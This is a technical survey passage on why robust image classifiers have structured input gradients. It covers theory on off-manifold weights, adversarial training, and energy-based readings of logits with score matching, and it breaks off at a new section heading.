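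Every update to $w_i$ is a sum of training inputs, so its normal part $\hat w_i$ never moves. At a point $x_0$ in the subspace, the normal component of the gradient of $N$ is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over the $k$ neurons that are active there. Each term has a squared length of about $\ell/(md)$. Which neurons are active depends only on the tangent parts of the weights, so the terms point in independent random directions and their squared lengths roughly add up to $k\ell/(md)$. Melamed and colleagues' bounds on the normal gradient are accordingly

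$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}\;\le\;\big\|(I-P)\nabla N(x_0)\big\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}},$$

each with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. With half the neurons active and 90% of directions normal, the length lies between 0.47 and 0.95, no matter how long training lasts or how many examples it uses. In this setting, the noise in an ordinary network's gradient is what remains of its random starting weights.

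Melamed and colleagues also prove that perturbations along a single normal direction can change the prediction for many inputs, even when the perturbations are short compared with the inputs. The proof requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons for images with 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10. They describe this condition as a limitation of their technique, and the gradient bounds do not depend on it.

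Two changes shrink the leftover component. If the weights start with standard deviation $\beta$, the upper bound becomes $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, so starting smaller helps in proportion. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$, each training step of size $\eta$ multiplies the normal weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the upper bound after $T$ steps is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}.$$

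This is the linear classifier's exponential decay in discrete steps. The decay can be slow. With $d=3{,}072$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, it takes about 87,000 steps to guarantee a normal gradient below $1/\sqrt d\approx0.018$.

Melamed and colleagues divided the first layer's starting weights in three-layer networks by various factors, trained the networks, and then attacked 200 points. The data were either points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions or MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights made the networks harder to fool with perturbations normal to the data subspace and with unrestricted perturbations, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

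He and colleagues prove that, for data in a subspace, training a fully connected ReLU network of any depth does not change the component of the first-layer weights normal to the subspace, and that adding a suitable weight penalty makes this component decay to zero. The later layers still change and can amplify whatever normal response remains. In an MNIST network with 98.14% test accuracy, they altered the first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least. The output for an image of a "2" stayed the same until they also moved the image in that direction. The proof does not carry over directly to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because each first-layer filter learns from small patches across the image.

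A drawback of weight decay is that it also shrinks the tangent weights. In He and colleagues' experiments, stronger decay made the networks less sensitive off the subspace but raised both training and test loss.

These theorems don't explain why ordinary image classifiers, which are routinely trained with weight decay, still have gradients that look like static. The decay may be too slow, but the normal weights may also come partly from training, not just from initialisation. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%, so the images vary slightly in them and the loss can act on the corresponding weights.

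### Narrow directions that carry information about the label

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary classifiers are fragile because they have learned too little from off-manifold directions. It counts high-variance directions as on the manifold and low-variance directions as off it. In its example, a classifier must separate birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less and separates the rest.

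Gradient descent learns slowly in narrow directions because the curvature of the loss in a direction grows with the variance of the data there. The same step size applies to every direction, so it has to be small enough for the most curved one, which makes it far too small for the flattest. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with curvature 1 in the wide direction and 0.01 in the narrow one. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight's error by 0.9 in the wide direction and by 0.999 in the narrow one. The error halves in about 7 steps in the wide direction and about 693 in the narrow one.

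Haldar and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, where each class fills a high-dimensional box. The boxes overlap in the wide directions, which have standard deviation $\sigma_\parallel$, and are separate in the narrow directions, which have standard deviation $\sigma_\perp$. The number of steps needed to learn the weights for the narrow directions grows as $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$, while the number for the wide directions does not depend on this ratio. The loss falls quickly to a level set by the overlap and then falls slowly, so training can appear finished while the decision boundary is still close to many points.

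On this account, adversarial training helps because perturbing the images in every direction adds variation along the narrow directions, which speeds up learning there. A robust linear classifier would have more weight on those directions, so its gradient would turn towards them, whereas the trade-off argument predicts that it would turn away.

The two accounts share a mechanism, though. He and colleagues' noisy linear model has the same slow rate, of order $1/\sigma^2$, but its narrow directions contain nothing about the label, so the best weights there are close to zero. In Haldar and colleagues' model, the narrow directions are essential for telling the classes apart. Robust training could therefore either remove or strengthen a normal component, depending on what the narrow directions of real images contain. Bordt and colleagues' results on digits fit the trade-off argument, since adversarial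 training made the gradients more tangent, but those digits lay exactly on their manifold. By contrast, *How to track your tangent space* (2026) argues that a trained network's capacity, its optimiser and any explicit penalties all constrain the normal part of its derivatives, and finds in experiments that this part is highly informative.

Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on unaltered images for up to 1,000 passes through MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The training loss was near zero after about 10 passes, but accuracy under attack kept rising. It rose faster with a second-order optimiser, which adapts its step to the curvature in each direction. With that optimiser, the networks reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 4,000 passes with an ordinary optimiser reached about 60% against attacks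 limited to 8/255, compared with the 47% they cite for an adversarially trained network.

The choice of attack, projected gradient descent, gives good reason to doubt these figures. After thousands of training passes, the loss gradient of a very confident classifier could be so close to zero that rounding errors stop the attack, even though small perturbations that change the answer still exist. Attacking the differences between logits would avoid this problem. The improvement also disappeared when the networks included batch normalization, a rescaling step standard in many image classifiers. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different kind of margin such networks tend to learn.

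### Adversarial training with perturbations of finite size

If the limit $\varepsilon$ on an $\ell_2$ attack is small, the highest loss the attack can cause is approximately $L+\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_2$. Adversarial training then works much like a gradient penalty, and the trade-off argument applies to the loss gradient. This approximation can be poor at the values of $\varepsilon$ people use in practice.

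For a linear classifier, the most that a perturbation of length up to $\varepsilon$ can change $w^\top x$ in either direction is exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|$, however large $\varepsilon$ is, so the attacker's power depends on $w$ only through its length. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses this fact to work out how adversarial training proceeds for models that depend on a single weighted sum of their inputs. Besides the usual term along the data, each update contains a term along $w$ that shrinks all the weights. If the data have no variance and a class mean of zero in some direction, only the shrinkage acts there.

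Take the points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ from the example of tilted boundaries, with the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes. Under attack, the margin $w_1$ by which $f$ favours the correct class falls to $w_1-\varepsilon\|w\|$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_2}{dt}=-\varepsilon\,q\,\frac{w_2}{\|w\|},$$

where $q$ is the probability of the wrong class at the attacked input. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $w=(3,4)$, the normal weight shrinks at a rate of 3.8% per unit of time. At $w=(10,4)$, where the classifier is about 99% confident even under attack, the rate is 0.05%. Unlike weight decay, adversarial training nearly stops removing the normal weight once the classifier withstands the attack comfortably.

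Sabelli shows that, with a squared-error loss and data from a single Gaussian, adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary training with an $\ell_2$ penalty that adapts during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a least-squares problem with a fixed penalty on squared weights. When that penalty is positive, the weights lie in the span of the data, as in the linear case above. The results hold as the dimension goes to infinity, with a fresh example at every step and a number of examples proportional to the dimension. Such a model's input gradient points along the same line everywhere, so the theory cannot describe a network whose gradient has to follow a curved manifold.

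*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses non-linear networks trained on artificial data that contain both robust and non-robust features. It proves that ordinary training learns the non-robust features, which gives good accuracy but poor robustness, and that adversarial training learns the robust ones. The paper does not define these features by their position relative to a manifold, so its result does not directly address the normal component of the gradient.

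The trade-off argument also depends on measuring perturbations by Euclidean length. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the corresponding penalty is on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, which doesn't split into tangent and normal parts. Suppose the data lie on the line through the origin and $(2,1)$, and the classifier's gradient $w$ must satisfy $2w_1+w_2=5$ to fit them. The shortest such gradient is $(2,1)$, which lies along the data. The one with the smallest sum of absolute values is $(2.5,0)$, which has a normal share of 0.2.

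### Deep networks on curved manifolds

The proofs about frozen weights require a flat manifold, where the same directions are normal at every point. On a circle around the origin, the $x_1$ direction is normal at $(1,0)$ but tangent at $(0,1)$, so training images near $(0,1)$ change the weight component that is normal at $(1,0)$. The data span the whole plane, so their span doesn't restrict the gradient, and no weight component stays frozen. For a linear classifier on this circle, the normal share of the gradient averages one half whatever the weights are. Only a more flexible model could make the normal part small everywhere. The trade-off argument therefore depends on how flexible the network is and on whether training finds the right solution.

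Training on noisy images is one way to remove the normal component of the gradient. If the noise is purely normal to a curved manifold and shorter than its reach, as He and colleagues point out, the training target becomes a function that is constant along the normals, so its gradient has no normal component. Wu and Maggioni study functions of this kind. In practice nobody knows the normal directions of image data, so the noise has to be added in every direction, and its tangent part makes the labels less accurate. ReLU networks also need a lot of data to benefit. In simulations by He and colleagues with flat data, their squared response to normal perturbations fell roughly as $N^{-0.4}$ with the number of examples $N$, compared with $N^{-1}$ for linear networks.

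Nobody has proved that robust training makes the gradients of a deep network run along a curved manifold. Melamed and colleagues list even a simpler question as an open problem, namely when ordinary training on a curved manifold leaves a network vulnerable to small normal perturbations. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that the trade-off argument could be proved under simplifying assumptions about the network. For adversarial training, the proof would also have to account for the attack moving away from the original image, to points where the gradient may be quite different and the nearest part of the manifold may run in another direction.

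## Reading a classifier's logits as an energy function

Under the off-manifold account, a robust gradient should lie along the image manifold, but a random vector along the manifold also looks structured. The energy-based account is more specific. It treats a classifier as a model of how probable each image is, so the gradient of a class's logit points towards images the model treats as more probable within that class. If the model is accurate, the gradient should look like a change that makes the image more typical of that class.

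### From logits to a density

An energy-based model turns a function $E(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{-E(x)}\,dx .$$

Low energy means high probability, and the constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to 1. Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, because the integral runs over every possible image.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used the logits of a classifier to define a joint density of images and labels:

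$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ now also sums over the classes. Summing the joint density over the classes gives the density of the image alone, $p(x)=\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}/Z$. Bayes' rule then gives the class probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}} .$$

This is the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's predictions are the same as before. The energy of an input is

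$$E(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)} .$$

The density within a class follows from dividing the joint density by $p(y)$, so that $\log p(x\mid y)=f_y(x)-\log Z-\log p(y)$. Only the logit depends on $x$, which means that

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x f_y(x).$$

The logit gradient therefore equals the class-conditional score of the implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, assume the classes are equally probable, but any fixed class probabilities give the same gradient.

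The identity holds for every classifier with differentiable logits, including those whose gradients look like noise, so it can't explain image-like gradients unless we also know whether the classifier's implicit density resembles that of real images. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients become more structured as the two densities get closer.

### Why cross-entropy does not make the score correct

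Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes neither the predictions nor the cross-entropy loss, because it cancels in the softmax. But it adds $\nabla g(x)$ to every logit gradient and multiplies the implicit density of images by a factor proportional to $e^{g(x)}$.

Suppose a picture has one pixel, with values $x$ centred on 1 for cats and on $-1$ for dogs, both Gaussian with variance 1 and equally common. The true log densities are, up to a constant,

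$$-\tfrac12(x-1)^2=-\tfrac12x^2+x-\tfrac12,\qquad -\tfrac12(x+1)^2=-\tfrac12x^2-x-\tfrac12 .$$

The terms shared by the two classes' log-densities cancel in the softmax, so logits of $x$ for "cat" and $-x$ for "dog" give exactly the right class probabilities. So do logits of $\tfrac12x^2+x$ and $\tfrac12x^2-x$. At $x=3$ the correct score for "cat" is $-2$, which points towards the centre of the cat distribution. The "cat" logits of these two classifiers have gradients of 1 and 4 there, which point away from it.

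We can even give one class any logit we like. Choosing $g=h-f_{cat}$ turns the "cat" logit into $h$. If $h$ is constant, the gradient of that logit is zero everywhere. But the difference between two classes' logit gradients does not change, because $g$ cancels when we subtract.

In a standard network, the data have little influence on which $g$ training produces. The last layer computes each logit as $f_j(x)=w_j^\top\phi(x)+b_j$, where $\phi(x)$ is the output of the previous layer. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to $w_j$ is $(p_j-1)\phi(x)$ for the correct class and $p_j\phi(x)$ for every other class, so the derivatives sum to zero across classes. The cross-entropy gradient therefore never changes the average of the $w_j$, while weight decay shrinks that average towards zero, which makes the average logit constant. In the one-pixel example, this gives the logits $x$ and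 $-x$. Their implicit density is proportional to $e^x+e^{-x}$, which is lowest between the two classes and grows without limit away from the data.

### The log-probability gradient

The log-probability is $\log p(y\mid x)=f_y(x)-\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla f_y(x)-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j(x),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability given to class $j$. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and $\sum_jp_j\nabla g=\nabla g$ to the sum, so it cancels. The sum is also the score of the implicit density of images, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$. Rearranging gives

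$$\nabla f_y(x)=\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)+\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

A logit gradient is thus the sum of the log-probability gradient, which determines how the prediction changes, and the implicit density's score, which by itself gives no information about the prediction. In the earlier two-pixel example, with logits $3a+2b$ and $3a-2b$, these parts are $(0,0.4)$ and $(3,1.6)$ at $b=0.55$, and they add up to the "cat" logit gradient $(3,2)$. The implicit density makes pictures with $a=1$ about 20 times as probable as those with $a=0$, whatever the training images look like.

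If the class probabilities and every class's score are correct, the log-probability gradient is correct too, because it is one class's score minus the score of all images together. The converse is false, as the one-pixel example shows.

Robust classifiers have visible structure in both kinds of gradient. The plots by Tsipras and colleagues show loss gradients, which do not depend on $g$. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) plots the gradients of $\log p(y\mid x)$, $\log p(x,y)$ and $\log p(x)$ for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, marking the 10% of pixel positions with the largest values. It concludes from these plots that robust networks pick up shapes more than textures. An explanation based only on a better density of images would not account for the structure in the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$.

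### A small change in loss can be a large change in gradient

Although $g$ cannot affect the log-probability gradient, a low loss does not guarantee that this gradient is right. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a high-frequency, low-amplitude sine wave to the loss. For instance, $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative with respect to the first pixel by up to 10. They also point out that a little noise can dominate the tiny loss gradient of a very confident classifier.

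Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove a version of this for proper class probabilities. They multiply the true probability of a class by $1+\delta_n\sin(nx_1)$ wherever that probability is not too close to 1, and adjust the other classes so that the probabilities still sum to 1. In a simulation with 50 input dimensions and $\delta_n=1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 reduced the excess cross-entropy (the amount above the minimum) from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, but the mean squared error of the log-probability gradient stayed at about 0.34. With $\delta_n=1/\sqrt n$, the excess fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 while the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300.

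Sahu and colleagues remove the problem by requiring the classifier to be smooth. They consider images with Gaussian noise added, as in diffusion models, and limit the first and second derivatives of the classifier's log-probability to bounds that the true log-probability also meets. An excess cross-entropy of $\varepsilon^2$ then implies a mean squared gradient error of at most order $d\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, for $d$ input dimensions. Halving this error bound therefore requires reducing the excess loss to roughly a quarter, and they prove that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ cannot be improved. They acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet all the conditions.

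They also trained two networks on noisy MNIST digits, one with smooth activation functions and one with kinked ones. The networks had nearly the same accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%) and loss (0.4013 and 0.4018), but the smooth one had smaller gradients and was better at steering a diffusion model towards a chosen digit. This suggests that robust training could improve gradients without improving the implicit density of images, by limiting how fast the outputs can change and so ruling out steep, fine ripples.

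### Training the implicit density

Grathwohl and colleagues called the implicit density a generative model hidden within every classifier, but they had to train it before it generated good images. Their joint energy-based model maximises

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x).$$

Maximising the first term is ordinary classifier training. To maximise the second, each update lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. The samples come from Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a step down the energy gradient and adds noise. Because the energy includes $g$, training on the second term does affect $g$.

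On CIFAR-10, the joint model classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of similar design. Most of the gap comes from removing batch normalization, which alone raised the ordinary network's error from 4.2% to 6.4%. The joint model's images had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 38.4, compared with about 25 for specialised generators of the time.

Grathwohl and colleagues reported that the sampling is slow and makes training unstable. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) still gives this instability as the reason to look for another sampler. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a generator trained against the model.

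*Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) uses the implicit score of a frozen speech classifier without relying on the score's accuracy. It computes gradients from the classifier's implicit density but uses them only as input features for another network, which learns the score from data.

### Score matching

Srinivas and Fleuret needed a way to make the implicit density better or worse and see what happened to the gradients. They used score matching, a method Hyvärinen published in 2005, which fits the score directly and so avoids both $Z$ and sampling. For the logit of class $y$, the aim is to minimise

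$$J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla f_y(x)-\nabla\log p_{\text{data}}(x\mid y)\big\|^2,$$

averaged over real images of that class. The true score is unknown, but integration by parts removes it. In one dimension, the term that contains it is

$$-\int p_{\text{data}}\,f'\,(\log p_{\text{data}})'\,dx=-\int f'\,p_{\text{data}}'\,dx=\int f''\,p_{\text{data}}\,dx ,$$

provided $f'p_{\text{data}}$ vanishes at the edges. With many pixels, the second derivative becomes the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of $f_y$ with respect to each pixel:

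$$J=\mathbb E\Big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2f_y(x)+\tfrac12\|\nabla f_y(x)\|^2\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

Everything inside the brackets can be computed from the classifier at the training images. For Gaussian data with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ and a logit of $-\tfrac12ax^2$, the bracket averages $-a+\tfrac12a^2s^2$. This average is lowest at $a=1/s^2$, which gives the correct score. Without the trace term, the minimum would be at $a=0$, where the density is flat, so the trace term creates the peaks at the data.

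Score matching determines $g$ up to a constant, but it is unaffected by a constant added to a single class's logit. Cross-entropy determines these per-class constants but does not depend on $g$. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) proves a related result for a model that classifies samples by how much noise they contain. The classification loss determines the densities only up to a common positive factor, and adding a form of score matching makes the solution unique.

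The trace is expensive, since a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and each needs its own second derivative. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it from the change in the logit under Gaussian noise $v$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2f_y(x)\approx\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_v\big[f_y(x+v)-f_y(x)\big].$$

In a Taylor expansion, the first-order term $\nabla f_y^\top v$ averages to zero and the second-order term averages to $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace. Each noise draw takes one extra evaluation of the network. Small noise makes the estimate erratic, because a single draw still contains the first-order term, and large noise makes the expansion inaccurate. Minimising the trace term makes the correct class's logit fall when noise is added to a real image.

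With a finite training set, the objective has no minimum. A network can put an ever sharper peak on each training image, where the gradient is zero and the trace goes to minus infinity. Srinivas and Fleuret found that adding noise to the inputs, the usual remedy, did not help, so they penalised the square of the estimated trace $h(x)$. The full loss is

$$L+\lambda\Big(h(x)+\tfrac12\|\nabla f_y(x)\|^2+\mu\,h(x)^2\Big).$$

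With this stabiliser, the best score for Gaussian data with independent pixels of variance $s_i^2$ points in the right direction but is too short by a factor of $1+2\mu\sum_i 1/s_i^2$. For the paper's $\mu=10^{-4}$ and 3,072 pixels of standard deviation 0.25, that factor is about 11. The gradient would look the same when scaled for display, but the implicit density would be much too flat.

### The CIFAR-100 experiment

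Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They replaced the ReLU activations with a smooth alternative because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. They trained the first network normally, the second with score matching, and the third with gradient-norm regularization of the logit gradient. They trained the fourth with "anti-score-matching", which raises the Hessian trace up to a threshold to make the implicit density worse.

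To compare the densities, they generated images by starting from random inputs and using gradient ascent to increase the logit of a chosen class. The GAN-test score is the percentage of these images that a separately trained classifier assigned to the chosen class.

| Training | Test accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
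| Gradient-norm regularization | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-regularized networks were smoother and less noisy. These two networks' logit gradients also looked most like image structure, and the anti-score-matched network's gradients were the noisiest.

They also measured the density ratio $e^{f_y(x+\eta)-f_y(x)}$ between an image with noise $\eta$ and the image itself. For the ordinary network the average ratio was above 1, so by this measure its implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones. Part of this effect may come from averaging ratios, because if noise is equally likely to raise or lower the logit by 1, the average ratio is 1.54 even though the average change is zero. Anti-score-matching made the ratio increase much faster as noise was added, and the other two methods made the networks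 robust to larger amounts of noise.

Srinivas and Fleuret used pixel-perturbation tests to check whether the gradients identify unimportant pixels. They set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how accurate the network remained. The score-matched and gradient-regularized networks did best, and the anti-score-matched one did worst. A robust network might tolerate any replacement better, so they repeated the test, choosing pixels with each network's gradients but always classifying with the ordinary network. The order was similar, and gradients from the score-matched and gradient-regularized networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. The trends were the same on CIFAR-10.

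The repeated test rules out one confounder, but it is odd evidence about explanation, because another network's gradient "explained" the ordinary network better than its own gradient did. Smoother gradients probably select connected regions of background, while noisy gradients select scattered pixels. Replacing scattered pixels adds fine grain to the object, which could hurt accuracy more. The whole experiment also cannot separate the effect of density from that of smoothness, because raising or lowering the Hessian trace changes both.

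### Why gradient-norm regularization did better

Gradient-norm regularization gave a higher GAN-test score than score matching, with less loss of accuracy. If image-like gradients come from an accurate implicit density, score matching should have done better, because it trains that density directly. Srinivas and Fleuret called the result surprising. They concluded that gradient-regularized networks model the density without being trained to, but they left the reason open.

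The poor result was partly due to the settings. In a sweep over 20 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, the best score-matched network reached 85.64% on the GAN-test with an accuracy of 75.37%. But only two of the 20 beat the single gradient-regularized network, and seven did worse than the ordinary one. Reducing $\mu$ tenfold from the best combination lowered the GAN-test result to 63.96%. Because the results are so sensitive to the settings, it is hard to count the poor result against the density hypothesis or the good one in its favor. Pang and colleagues also had trouble using scores to train classifiers, because in their initial experiments the scores estimated from data varied too much to be useful.

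There is a simpler explanation for the success of the gradient penalty. Averaged over the classes at an image, with the classifier's own probabilities as weights, the squared length of the logit gradient splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\|\nabla f_y\|^2=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\|\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\|^2+\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2 .$$

The cross term is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes their gradients add up to zero. In the two-pixel example, the average is 13, of which 11.56 comes from the score of the implicit density and 1.44 from the log-probability gradients.

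If the classifier's probabilities match the true labels, the penalty measures this average. Training could then remove the last term without changing any prediction, by choosing $g(x)=-\log\sum_ce^{f_c(x)}$. Each logit would become the log-probability of its class, and the implicit density would be the same for every image. A flexible enough network would therefore have a worse model of which images are common, and any structure in its logit gradients would come from $p(y\mid x)$ alone. Changing an image to raise such a logit leads to images that clearly belong to a class, and these score well on the GAN-test. So a high score on this test is weak evidence that gradient-norm regularization improves the density.

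Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, penalise the size of $\nabla\log p(x)$ by itself. On MNIST digits paired with an irrelevant pattern, this raised accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack from 0% to 29%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99% to 93%. Gradient-norm regularization reached 21% under the same attack. A network could in principle satisfy the penalty by adjusting $g$ without becoming more robust, but real networks evidently do not adjust $g$ separately from their predictions, so the argument about ideal solutions may describe them only loosely.

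Yang and colleagues also retested score matching on photographs of celebrities in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Score matching raised accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst from 49.9% to 59.8%, while gradient-norm regularization raised it to 82.7%. On a set of birds with misleading backgrounds, both methods reached about 58%, below the ordinary network's 63%. These tests concern reliance on misleading features more than the appearance of gradients. In a pixel-perturbation test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their own penalty beat both methods, although it flattens the implicit density of images instead of fitting it to the data. However, that test measured changes in logits, and Srinivas and Fleuret had warned that these reflect the implicit density as well as the classification.

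### Varying the weight on the density

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, the cleanest recent comparison, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained joint energy-based models with a weight $\alpha$ on the density term and $1-\alpha$ on the classification term. They used 11 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and kept the architecture and data fixed. For ImageNet, they compared maps of the features each network relied on with maps of where people had clicked to mark the informative parts of an image.

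The match was best at $\alpha=0.3$, where the maps concentrated on the parts of the object that people had marked. With no weight on the density, the maps were diffuse and fragmented, and at values above 0.3 they lost focus again. Some density training therefore helps, but Srinivas and Fleuret's proposal that a better density gives more explanatory gradients does not hold across the whole range. The split of the logit gradient suggests that this is because the score of the implicit density depends on everything that makes an image probable, including its background, while people click on what identifies the object.

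In a separate experiment with computer-rendered surfaces, by contrast, the models' generated images generally became more plausible as $\alpha$ increased. A good density may therefore matter more for generating images than for highlighting the relevant parts of one. However, the ImageNet models worked on a compressed code for each image, and Chang Ortega and colleagues used the decoder to convert the maps back to pixels, so some of their structure may come from the decoder.

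## How adversarial training reshapes the energy

Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy-based models need a separate density term and a slow sampling loop to generate good images. Adversarial training has neither, yet Santurkar and colleagues generated recognisable images with an adversarially trained classifier. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial training improves the implicit density as a by-product, because it repeatedly finds high-energy inputs near real images and lowers their energy.

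### Raising the energy and lowering it again

Zhu and colleagues work with the joint energy of an image and a label, $E(x,y)=-f_y(x)$, which is the logit with its sign reversed. Together with the energy of the image alone, $E(x)$, it gives the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\log p(y\mid x)=E(x,y)-E(x).$$

The attack starts at a real image $x$ and changes it to increase this difference, producing an attacked image $\hat x$. The weight update then reduces the difference at $\hat x$. Zhu and colleagues tracked both steps over 50 passes through CIFAR-10. On average, the attack raised the joint energy and the update lowered it throughout training. The update's effect on the image energy $E(x)$ was close to zero and varied in sign.

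A calculation for the last layer shows why the two energies can behave differently. Let $\phi$ be the input to that layer at $\hat x$. A small step of size $\eta$ on its weights raises the correct logit by $\eta(1-p_y)\|\phi\|^2$ and lowers every other logit by $\eta p_c\|\phi\|^2$, so the joint energy for the correct label always falls. With two classes, the image energy changes by approximately

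$$-\eta\|\phi\|^2(1-p_y)(2p_y-1).$$

The image energy falls if the classifier still gives the correct label more than half the probability, and rises if the attack has succeeded. When $p_y=0.3$, the joint energy falls by 0.7 and the image energy rises by 0.28, in units of $\eta\|\phi\|^2$. When $p_y=0.8$, the joint energy falls by 0.2 and the image energy falls by 0.12.

Zhu and colleagues plotted the joint energy around a CIFAR-10 photograph along two random directions. For an ordinary network, the energy at the photograph was high and changed steeply, and the low-energy region lay elsewhere, so moving toward lower energy would lead away from real images. For an adversarially trained network, the energy near the photograph was lower and smoother, although the lowest region was still away from the photograph.

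They also reasoned that random noise should find high-energy inputs too, but less efficiently than an attack. To test this, they trained three classifiers, each on images with a different level of Gaussian noise, and generated pictures from each classifier. Objects were hard to make out with the weakest noise, but cars, birds and ships were recognisable when the noise was three times as large, the strongest level tested. The three classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean images.

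An energy that is flat around real images may be inaccurate. If images were Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 3,072 pixel values, a typical image would lie at a distance of about 55 from the centre, and the true energy would have a gradient of length 55 there, whereas a flat energy would have a gradient of zero.

Zhu and colleagues' own measurements have the same problem. They evaluated the score-matching objective without its unknown constant and took lower values to mean a better fit to the true score. The value was 6.97 for an ordinary network and 2.83 for an adversarially trained one. But a constant logit gives 0, and the correct score gives a negative number (minus half the average squared length of the true score). By this measure, both networks fit the score worse than a constant logit, which treats all images as equally probable. If the networks used ReLU activations, the objective's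 trace term is zero almost everywhere, and the objective is half the average squared length of the logit gradient. The drop from 6.97 to 2.83 would then show only that adversarial training shortened the gradient.

### What maximum likelihood would add

Joint energy-based models rely on maximum-likelihood training. For the joint energy, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

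$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x,y)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x',y')\big].$$

For adversarial training it is

$$\nabla_\theta E(\hat x,y)-\sum_c p(c\mid\hat x)\,\nabla_\theta E(\hat x,c),$$

averaged over the training images.

| | Maximum likelihood | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the energy of | real images with their labels | attacked images with the original labels |
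| Raises the energy of | images and labels drawn from the model | the same attacked images with the labels the classifier predicts |
| Finds the other images by | going down the energy, with added noise | going up the loss, close to a real image |

Both methods contrast an image-label pair that should have low energy with one to which the model assigns too low an energy. But in adversarial training the two pairs contain the same image with different labels, so the update never compares the energies of two images. Adding a function $g(x)$ to every logit changes neither the attack nor the loss, so adversarial training alone cannot determine how probable one image is relative to another. It lowers the joint energy around real images only because networks do not shift all their logits together, although the loss would allow it.

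Adversarial training also never uses inputs farther than $\varepsilon$ from a training image. In maximum-likelihood training, the sampler can reach a region of noise images that happens to have low energy, and the update then raises the energy there. Adversarial training would not correct such a region.

### Attacks as samples from the model

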